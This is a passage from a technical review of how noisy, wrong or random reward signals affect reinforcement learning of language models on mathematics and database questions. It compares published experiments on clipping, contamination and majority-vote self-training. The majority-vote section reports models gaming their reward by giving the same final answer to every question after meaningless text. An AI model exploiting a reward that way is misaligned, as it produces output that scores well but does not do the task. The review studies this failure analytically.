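El Mansouri's team also trained without clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO. Clipping stops rewarding further changes once the new model's probability for a piece of text differs from the old model's by more than a set proportion, often about 20%. It makes no difference in Rad's equation, where the steps are too small to reach the limit, but in real training it can restrict how far a single wrong reward moves the model. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the lack of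 clipping may have caused part of the damage.

These settings don't explain why losses within the same paper ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi say the effect depends strongly on the model, and other experiments also suggest this. On arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues found that random errors mostly delayed learning, but an OLMo model ended with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct responses.

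Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in Lv's experiment when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts that learning should only have slowed. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning, since it also did worse than the Qwen models when there was no noise.

The training algorithm may have contributed. Lv's team used PPO, which compares each reward with the prediction of a second model, the critic, while GRPO compares it with the group's average. If all four responses to a question are wrong and an error reverses their rewards, the rewards still equal their average, so GRPO reinforces none of the responses. In PPO, all four can score above the critic's prediction, so training reinforces them. This happens more often with weaker models.

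Llama-3.1-8B can also be unstable without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, its MBPP score peaked at 65.8 and then fell to 50.5. With rewards reversed in 10% of groups, it peaked at 65.1 and ended at 54.2. If such a model collapses under noisy rewards, a developer needs a clean run of the same length to tell how much of the decline the noise caused.

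## Experiments with wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer rewards only the responses that match it and marks every correct one wrong, every time the question comes up. A random flip that reverses the rewards for a whole group instead rewards every wrong response, but the rewards will probably be right the next time.

On a question with a wrong reference answer, no correct response earns the reward, so J is zero if no wrong response matches the reference and negative if some do. J for the whole dataset can still be well above zero if most questions have correct references. Whether the model learns the right answer to such a question therefore depends on what it learns from the other questions.

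### Wasted questions and misleading questions

Suppose the model answers the falling stone question eight times. Four responses end in the correct "20 m/s", two in "10 m/s" and two in "400 m/s". The table shows each response's advantage under the right reference, under a flip of the whole group, and under two wrong references. The wrong references are "2 m/s", which lost a zero when a program extracted it from the web page, and "10 m/s", which comes from a page whose author calculated the average speed.

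| Responses | Right reference (20 m/s) | Group flipped | Wrong reference "2 m/s" | Wrong reference "10 m/s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four × "20 m/s" | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two × "10 m/s" | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Two × "400 m/s" | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reference is "2 m/s", no response matches it, so all rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. The computing time for eight responses is wasted. With "10 m/s" as the reference, training reinforces the mistake and gives the correct responses the same penalty as "400 m/s". If only one response had matched the reference, its advantage would have been 2.65.

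*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if its probability is exactly zero. Language models give almost any answer some small probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight responses, and one with a probability of 10% appears in 57%. A reference can also change type during training. If the model stops confusing the two speeds, "10 m/s" disappears from its responses and the reference becomes inactive.

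Most rewards can be correct even when most references are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used the model's majority answer as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong reference either. In the stone example, the verifier correctly rejects four of the eight responses when the reference is "2 m/s", although the model learns nothing from the question.

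### Separating harm from waste

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways to separate the two effects. The first run used the true answers. The second used the majority answer among the model's own responses, which is always active because the model has just produced it. The third also used majority answers but left out the questions where the majority was wrong.

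Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed when the model trained on all majority answers, but it stayed stable when the wrong ones were removed. Neither run could learn the right answer directly from the questions whose majority answer was wrong, so the collapse came from reinforcing wrong answers, not from losing usable questions. But majority answers can get worse as the model does, and their accuracy was already falling before the collapse. An answer from a web page stays the same during training, so it can't cause this feedback loop.

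Wang and colleagues also measure how much a wrong reference changes the training signal. Their "corrective advantage gap" is the square root of the summed squared differences between each response's advantage under the right reference and under the wrong one. In the stone example, the gap is 2.8 for "2 m/s" and 5.0 for "10 m/s". Flipping the whole group gives 5.7, so a single flip distorts the signal more than either wrong reference. A wrong reference does more damage over time because the distortion recurs every time the model trains on the problem.

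### Accuracy on clean and noisy questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the reference answers. Inactive replacements were strings that the model was unlikely to write, while active ones were wrong answers taken from the model's current responses during training. The active replacements change as the model changes, which probably makes them more harmful than fixed ones.

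The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the others.

| Share of wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
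| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active references led to lower scores than inactive ones at every level. When 90% of the references were wrong, the model trained with active references scored lower than before training, while the model trained with inactive references still gained more than 11 points in mathematics from only 80 correct references. Between 30% and 70%, the two types differed by less than 2 points in mathematics. The gap at 10% was 6.3 points, but chance differences between runs probably explain part of it, since only 80 questions had wrong references.

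Inactive references may do harm beyond wasting their own questions. When the team trained on 4,000 problems with half the references inactive, the model scored 40.5 in mathematics. It had 2,000 correct references to learn from, but scored lower than the model trained with 720 correct references out of 800. One possible reason is that questions without any signal take up space in each training batch, which weakens the updates from the other questions.

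The team also tracked accuracy separately for clean and noisy questions in a run with 50% wrong references. They counted a question as solved if the model's majority answer was correct, even if it did not match the reference. Accuracy on both groups rose together at first, to more than 60% in a run with active references. Later it kept rising on the clean questions and lagged behind on the noisy ones.

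Yang and colleagues attribute the shared rise to the parameters that all questions have in common. A model that learns from clean physics questions to distinguish average speed from final speed will also do better on the stone question, even if its reference is "10 m/s". They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the correct answer gains on the wrong one as long as the share of wrong references is below

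ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and noisy questions, and γ measures how much an update on a clean question helps on a noisy one. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The proof also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference, which is false when the reference is the model's usual mistake.

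The formula may explain why the two groups later separate. As the model solves more of the clean questions, more of their response groups contain only correct responses, which have zero advantage. G_c then shrinks and the limit falls, while the wrong references keep pushing in the other direction.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that the model itself had produced, an especially harmful kind of reference. They started with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which had reported that training only on wrong answers brought a model's MATH-500 score to within 5 points of the score from training on clean data. They removed the 16.4% of answers that turned out to be correct, which left 12,769 problems.

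They argue that mistakes by GPT-5 Pro, which listed the valid answers to each problem, could only shrink the dataset. This is true if GPT-5 Pro lists an invalid answer, because a wrong reference that matches it is then removed. But if GPT-5 Pro misses a valid answer, a correct reference can stay in the data that is supposed to be all wrong. Slightly less than 100% of the references may therefore be wrong, which would make the measured harm too small.

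The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes over the data, about 600 steps, using 16 responses per question and no KL penalty. The tests were MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions. AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 came out after the model's last update, so the model can't have seen them in its original training.

With 10% wrong references, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data. The loss grew with the share of wrong references and reached 9.8 points at 100%. This steady decline over many noise levels is better evidence that wrong references lower accuracy than the result at 10%. A single AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points if the five tests count equally, so a 1.5-point loss would mean little by itself.

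One of the two baselines Zhu and Kang added was a format baseline, which rewarded a response for putting its answer in the expected box, whatever the answer was. Training on wrong answers was no better than this baseline and up to 5.6 points worse. Any improvement over the untrained model could therefore have come from learning the format.

The other baseline used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the reference. The team stopped this run after two passes because the model was collapsing, and its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because random references should be mostly inactive. Even if all 16 responses gave different whole numbers in that range, the chance that one matched the reference would be 1.6%, or about one question per batch of 64.

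One explanation is that each of these rare matches receives an advantage of 3.87 and can reward any way of arriving at a number. Common training algorithms also make larger updates when the signal is usually weak, which may have amplified the effect. The run had no correct references to counteract these accidental matches, whereas Yang's model still had 80 correct ones at the highest noise level. Inactive references seem to be fairly harmless only if the dataset also contains correct ones.

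### Why the model's own mistakes are easy to learn

The average reward was 149% higher during training on wrong references than on clean ones. The model had produced these wrong answers before, so it could easily produce them again. Its outputs also became more uniform and were 5% to 24% shorter than after clean training. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model is rewarded for what it already tends to write and has little incentive to explore other solutions.

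The results for pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, fit this explanation. The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt but up to 6.1 points worse with several. Training had made some correct solutions so rare that repeated sampling no longer found them. Training on clean data raised pass@k, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause this decline.

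With wrong reference answers, the model's accuracy peaked after about 200 training steps and then declined, while with clean data it kept improving until about step 600. The measured accuracy gap therefore depends on when training stops, and a short run might have shown a much smaller one.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same kind of error in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and found less damage. For a share of 2,048 questions, they replaced the reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong references, most models scored close to what they did with clean references. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong references. Llama models got worse at 50% and above, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

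The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues used only questions that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could produce correct responses to all of them. Zhu and Kang used problems that the model had got wrong, and it probably produced few correct responses to many of them. The two results are also closer at low noise than the conclusions suggest, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could count as close to clean training.

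### Correcting human errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They trained five open models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on BIRD, the collection of database questions from their audit. Each model trained once on the 600 original items, 62% of which contained errors, and once on the corrected version. They rewarded a response if its query returned the same data as the reference query.

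All five models scored lower when trained with the original references than with the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test had 498 questions, so the standard error of a single score is at most 2.2 points. Unlike the large training runs on web data, this experiment measures the harm from wrong references directly, because the team corrected the data and trained again.

The test questions came from a version of BIRD in which another group had corrected 32% of the items. If the original answers had been used for grading, a model that had learned the annotators' habits might have scored higher by repeating their mistakes.

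A loss of 6 to 12 points may seem small for an error rate of 62%. One reason could be that a faulty query sometimes returns the right data by chance, for example when the database contains no entry that would reveal the fault. The reward is then correct even though the reference is wrong. Other errors may be easy to imitate. For example, if annotators regularly forget to remove duplicates, a model can learn to leave them in.

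### Different errors behind opposite conclusions

Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the contradiction by pointing out that one side tested random flips and the other tested wrong answers that follow the model's own errors. The experiments differ in which responses a faulty signal rewards and in whether the same error recurs.

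| Experiment | Responses that the faulty signal rewards | When the question comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | All wrong responses | Each question came up at most once |
| Plesner and colleagues, code (whole groups) | Those that fail the tests | The program draws new errors |
| Yang and colleagues, inactive | None | Same reference |
| Yang and colleagues, active | Those that match a wrong answer from the current responses | Reference follows the model |
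| Rahman and colleagues | Those that match the model's most frequent wrong answer | Same reference |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Those that match a wrong answer from the untrained model | Same reference |
| Zhu and Kang, BIRD | Those that return the same data as a faulty human query | Same reference |

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their flips "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", and they do not claim that training withstands persistent errors. Training visits each question about 33 times, so flips that are new on each visit can largely cancel out, whereas a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time.

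Lv and colleagues' model saw no question twice, so repetition can't explain their mild result. Their flips rewarded all wrong responses alike, so they favoured no particular mistake, and training on the clean questions counteracted them. Using the model's own wrong answers as references favours mistakes it already makes, and the effects add up if it makes the same mistake on many questions.

The two papers measured similar losses on MATH-500, although their titles suggest a larger difference. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Lv's model scored 3.8 points below clean training. With 50% wrong references, Zhu and Kang's best run scored about 3 points below. The two studies used different models and algorithms, so these figures don't show which kind of error is worse. Both models still improved on their starting scores.

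### Which case web data resembles

The wrong answers in web data come from page authors and text-extraction programs, not from the model in training, so they should match the model's responses less often than the references in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment do. A wrong answer is likely to be inactive if extraction cut off a number or paired the question with a neighbouring question's answer. An answer based on a common misconception, such as the average speed of the stone, is more likely to be active, because a model trained on web text may give the same answer.

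In the TriviaQA audit, the model had clearly failed all three questions with wrong reference answers, so its answers seldom matched those references. Three cases are far too few for an estimate, but these questions look more wasted than misleading.

The BIRD experiment is the closest to web data because people made the dataset's errors, but its error rate is unusually high. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary by the sponsor of Zhu and Kang's research, calls a noise rate of 50% reasonable based on database questions like BIRD's. The rate for unchecked web answers probably lies between that 50% and the 3% to 7% for carefully prepared short answers.

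Yeo's team and the *General-Reasoner* team kept only reference answers that a strong model matched. This kind of filter removes most inactive errors but fewer of the active ones, so a filtered dataset can have a lower error rate while a larger share of its remaining errors is active. Solutions written by language models may have the same problem, particularly if the model that wrote them and the model in training belong to the same family and make similar mistakes.

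After an audit identifies the wrong references, a developer can sample a group of responses to each affected question from the model before training and count how often at least one response matches the wrong reference. If 20% of a dataset's references are wrong and hardly any are matched, training on them mainly wastes computing time. If half of them are matched, training rewards a mistake the model already makes on a tenth of all questions.

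## Why the same noisy signal helps one base model and fails another

A base model can improve even when its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, assigning each reward by coin toss. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Theory predicts only random drift in the coin-toss case, because a coin toss rewards correct and incorrect answers equally often, which makes J zero.

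A model can therefore improve after training on silver data for reasons other than the silver answers. The base model determines how much of the improvement could have another cause.

### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues compared five kinds of reward. The table shows the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the reference answer | +29.1 |
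| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Matching a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the expected box | +13.8 |

The model reached similar accuracy whether the program randomly rewarded 70% of responses or 0.1%, though the reward probability affected how quickly the model learned.

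The team then repeated the experiment with a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its fine-tuned version improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models improved little with random, wrong-answer or format rewards, and some got worse.

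Part of Qwen's large gain comes from a low starting score. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's performance by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including the original paper, with official or standardised scores. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

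*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different prompt and measured 64% for the same untrained model on the same test. Random rewards raised this by 6 points, to an average of 70% over six runs. Shao's model gained 21 points but finished at nearly the same level, 70.8%.

### Habits that clipping might amplify

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code and predicts its output without being able to run it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, and those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

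Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points without training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses containing code were excluded. Rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still improved its MATH-500 accuracy, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

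A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else in training must favour it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 80% to 96% before clipping removes the incentive for a further increase, while a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. In their account, this gradually makes the model favour what it already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a robust improvement.

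Chen and colleagues dispute this. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same model, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this calculation isn't decisive, because the unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards. Even a small correction could add up if it always pushes in the same direction.

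Their experiments are stronger evidence, because the model's accuracy rose on average from 64% to 70% in runs without clipping. Shao and colleagues had also seen some unclipped runs reach high accuracy, but attributed this to chance because the results varied so much between random seeds. Clipping is evidently not necessary for a gain, but whether it makes a gain more likely is still disputed. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as their main explanation and add that large gains from random rewards need not reflect an improvement in capability.

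### Test problems from pre-training

A model may also have seen the test problems in its pre-training data, which researchers call contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes results for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME unreliable. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper tested models by giving them the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

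The same team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model can have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Shao's results on newer problems fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On AIME 2025, which came out after the training data for all the models in the study had been collected, every reward other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct answers had a clear advantage. The test is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the gains from spurious rewards were much smaller than on AIME 2024.

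Memorised answers can't explain everything, though. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems were changed so that a memorised answer would be wrong, but stopped using code when the same problems were given a different story. The model may therefore have learned methods for familiar types of problem as well as individual answers.

### Stronger and weaker models

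Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training problems. With random rewards, the MATH-500 accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 66% to 74% on average. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, barely changed, going from 48% to 49%.

If the small Qwen model was trained on the test, as the larger one apparently was, the second result shows that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. The first result doesn't show that a gain is possible without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

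Their mathematical argument also explains less than they suggest. If c of G responses are correct, they calculate how much of the credit due to those responses is lost on average when a coin toss decides the rewards:

average loss = c(G − c)/G

For 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so training disturbs a strong model less. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct. In every case, the loss equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given, so on average nothing is left to reinforce correct responses. The formula can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve. Another theorem in the paper separates false positives from false negatives and shows that false positives cause a smaller share of the loss in stronger models, but this also describes less harm rather than an improvement.

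### The same responses and rewards for two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether response quality can explain the difference between models. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one after 5 billion further tokens of more carefully selected data. Each version wrote responses to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to these responses, then trained both versions on each set of rewarded responses, 16 times per combination.

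| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. The problems were synthetic, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

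The averages also obscure large differences between runs. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A team that ran this experiment once would probably have seen little or no improvement, but could have seen accuracy rise to 80%.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model couldn't have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions, so training must have strengthened something that the instruction prompted, perhaps working step by step or marking the final answer properly.

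A model may respond to random rewards on one task but not on another. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two of its tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, although the model almost never wrote code. OLMo gained nothing from random rewards on MATH-500 in Shao's experiments, but some of Mao's OLMo runs gained a great deal on simpler arithmetic. Dividing models into Qwen and the rest is therefore too simple. These rewards probably help when a model already has a useful method for the task but doesn't always use it.

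### Wrong labels in three subjects

Random rewards are an extreme case, since most silver data contains many correct answers. Rahman and colleagues studied the more realistic case where some reference answers are wrong. They trained general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 math models with 1.5 and 7 billion, and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion.

The questions came from three domains that differ in how much related text the models had probably seen:

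- Mathematics, which is common in pre-training data.
- Science, with questions from physics, chemistry and biology, which is less common.
- Graph puzzles, two kinds of computer-generated problem that are rare in pre-training data.

The team varied the share of wrong references from 0% to 90%. Qwen models tolerated more of them in mathematics and science than Llama did, and more than Qwen did on graph puzzles. Clipping can't explain these differences, because the team updated the model only once per batch of responses. The new and old probabilities were therefore equal at each update, so clipping never took effect.

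Qwen's rewards were lower throughout training when more of the references were wrong, because it had more trouble matching the wrong ones. Llama's rewards in mathematics were nearly the same at every noise level. It learned to produce the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the answer to each question.

To measure how quickly a model exhausts its training questions, Rahman and colleagues define reward saturation. If r̄ₜ is the average training reward at step t and r̄_max is the highest value during the run, the saturation step is

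t_sat = the first t at which r̄ₜ ≥ 0.99 × r̄_max

The search for the saturation step excludes the last 50 steps of the run. The table shows the saturation step for models trained on only eight questions.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Graph puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 268 | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 161 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 61 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | | | 150 |
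| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | | | 29 |

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its reward stopped rising, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8. Neither gained much afterwards. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model learns transferable methods while its reward is still rising, and that noise does more harm to models whose reward saturates early.

The pattern is clear for Llama but less so within the Qwen family. On graph puzzles, where Qwen tolerated wrong references poorly, it saturated after 150 steps. In mathematics and science, where Qwen models tolerated them well, the general 1.5B model saturated after 161 to 170 steps. This difference is too small for a developer to reliably predict how well a model will tolerate wrong references.

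The comparison between families is also uneven. The Llama models had already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen models were base models that could still gain by learning to state their answers in the expected form. Models can learn that form just as well from wrong references as from correct ones, so part of Qwen's robustness may come from better formatting.

### Does the reasoning support the answer?

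Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's responses in mathematics were more varied than Qwen's, which contradicts the common explanation that a model saturates early because it tries too few different approaches. They therefore asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response was sufficient to justify the final answer and consistent with it. The judge labelled each response aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and they defined reasoning faithfulness as the share of aligned responses.

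For the falling stone, a response is aligned if it derives 20 m/s from the height and gravity, and misaligned if it reaches the same answer by claiming "the speed equals the height".

A much lower share of Llama's correct math responses were aligned than of Qwen's, which could explain why Llama tolerates noise badly. If the reasoning doesn't determine the answer, a model can learn a wrong answer to one question without changing its method, and it can learn a right answer without learning a method that helps on other questions.

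Faithfulness alone did not separate the models in the other domains. In science, nearly all models had a high share of aligned responses, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar shares. The models that generalised best stood out only when the team measured how varied the aligned responses were. The measure also depends on a language-model judge, and the team checked only a small number of its verdicts by hand.

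### Preparing Llama for weak supervision

Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training causes the difference by preparing Llama-3.2-3B in several ways before reinforcement learning. They further pre-trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned every version on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solution as the target.

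The resulting models went through reinforcement learning under three forms of weak supervision: eight questions with correct answers, majority-vote labels, and reference answers of which 70% were wrong. The table shows how much they improved on mathematics and science tests. The instruction-tuned model is Meta's own version.

| Preparation | Eight questions | Majority vote | 70% wrong references |
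|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | None | None | None |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | None | None | None |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | Modest | Modest | None |
| Further pre-training, then solutions | None | None | Modest |
| Further pre-training, then reasoning | Largest | Largest | Largest |

The same architecture failed or succeeded depending on its earlier training, so the difference between Qwen and Llama is not inherent to either model family. Fine-tuning on reasoning also raised faithfulness and delayed saturation, as the team had predicted.

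Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on explicit reasoning is necessary and that further pre-training amplifies its effect. This holds for the first two forms of supervision, but with 70% wrong references, which most resemble silver data, only the two versions with further pre-training improved. Knowledge of the subject therefore seems to have mattered more in that case, although fine-tuning on reasoning made the gain larger.

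This preparation also requires a lot of trusted data. The team fine-tuned the model on 43,500 solutions whose final answers had been checked as correct, then trained it on 2,048 questions with mostly wrong answers. The experiment covers one small model and one training subject, and it doesn't establish how much checked data the method needs.

### Labels from the model's own votes

In the most extreme form of weak supervision, the label is the majority answer among the model's own responses. These labels contain no outside information, so any gain depends on the majority answer being correct more often than a single response.

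Training on a model's own majority answers can bring large early gains. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues trained on test questions, using the majority answer in place of the reference answer and recomputing it as the model changed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024. When Shao and colleagues repeated the method on ten models, it worked consistently for Qwen models but often did not improve models from other families.

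*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) compared majority labels with correct ones, also on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It measured average accuracy over 32 responses per question on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training questions came from MATH or older AIME competitions, the best score from majority labels matched the best score from correct labels.

On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, the run trained on majority labels and the run trained on correct answers improved together at first. The majority-label run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other run's final performance, and then collapsed. A similar collapse occurred on MATH when training continued for more than two passes.

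During the collapse, the training reward jumped towards its maximum while test accuracy fell. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the objective rewards this behavior, because responses that all give the same answer match the majority and earn the full reward, whether or not the answer is correct. Giving one answer to everything is also easier than solving the problems.

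Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern elsewhere. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In one study, every reward of this kind used with a large training set eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

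Rahman and colleagues found gains only for the mathematically specialised Qwen models, while a general 3B model improved on science for a time and then collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks on a small validation set with correct answers. This still requires some gold data, but much less than training on gold data would.

A developer who replaces doubtful web answers, which stay fixed during training, with the current model's majority vote would introduce this risk.

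### Why 92% of rewards can be correct

The experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which 37% of labels but 92% of rewards were correct, comes from *TTRL*. If a question's label is correct and responses are compared with it accurately, all rewards for that question are correct, so the errors must come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels. An overall error rate of 8% means that about 13% (0.08/0.63) of the rewards for those questions were wrong. With 16 responses per question, that would be about two wrong rewards for each.

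A high share of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a question. Four give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer, and nine give other wrong answers, none of which appears more than twice. The majority answer is therefore wrong.

| Responses | Number | Reward | Is the reward correct? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 4 | 1 | No | +1.73 |
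| Right answer | 3 | 0 | No | −0.58 |
| Other wrong answers | 9 | 0 | Yes | −0.58 |

Nine of the 16 responses (56%) are scored correctly, but only wrong responses earn a reward. Training therefore makes the shared mistake more likely and treats the right answer the same as the remaining wrong ones. J for this question is 0 − 4/13, or −0.31.

The contrast can be greater on harder questions. If two of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 14 each give a different wrong answer, 88% of the rewards are correct, but the two rewarded responses are wrong and each gets an advantage of 2.65.

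The share of correct rewards is high in such cases because most responses to hard questions are wrong and go unrewarded. A developer learns more from the share of rewarded responses that are correct, along with J. Developers should measure both separately for easy and hard questions, since a good average can hide a negative J on the hard ones.

### Reading a result from silver data

A gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that silver answers are good, because random rewards can produce much of the same gain. In Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote labels achieved 93% of the gain from correct answers. Random rewards gained 21.4 points, and subtracting this from both gains lowers the share to 74% (5.7 of 7.7 points). For wrong answers, the share falls from 83% to 35%, and the remaining 2.7 points could be chance.

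A format-reward baseline is needed as well as a random-reward one, because the two can capture different effects. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than format rewards did, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained more reliably from format rewards. Zhu and Kang's format baseline did at least as well as training on wrong answers. Mao's lottery is a reason to run the random baseline several times and report the average alongside the best run.

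Few silver-data results include such comparisons across several model families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. *General-Reasoner*'s main results come from four Qwen models, so a format-reward run on the same questions would help show how much of their improvement came from the web answers.

Using Llama-3.1-8B may not protect Yeo and colleagues' comparison from this problem, because a model's family alone is a poor guide to how it will react. They had first fine-tuned the model on long reasoning from a stronger model, which makes it similar to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which gained 8 points from random rewards in Chen's experiment. Yeo's model was weaker at the start, so it might not have responded in the same way. Only a random-reward run from the same starting point could settle this.

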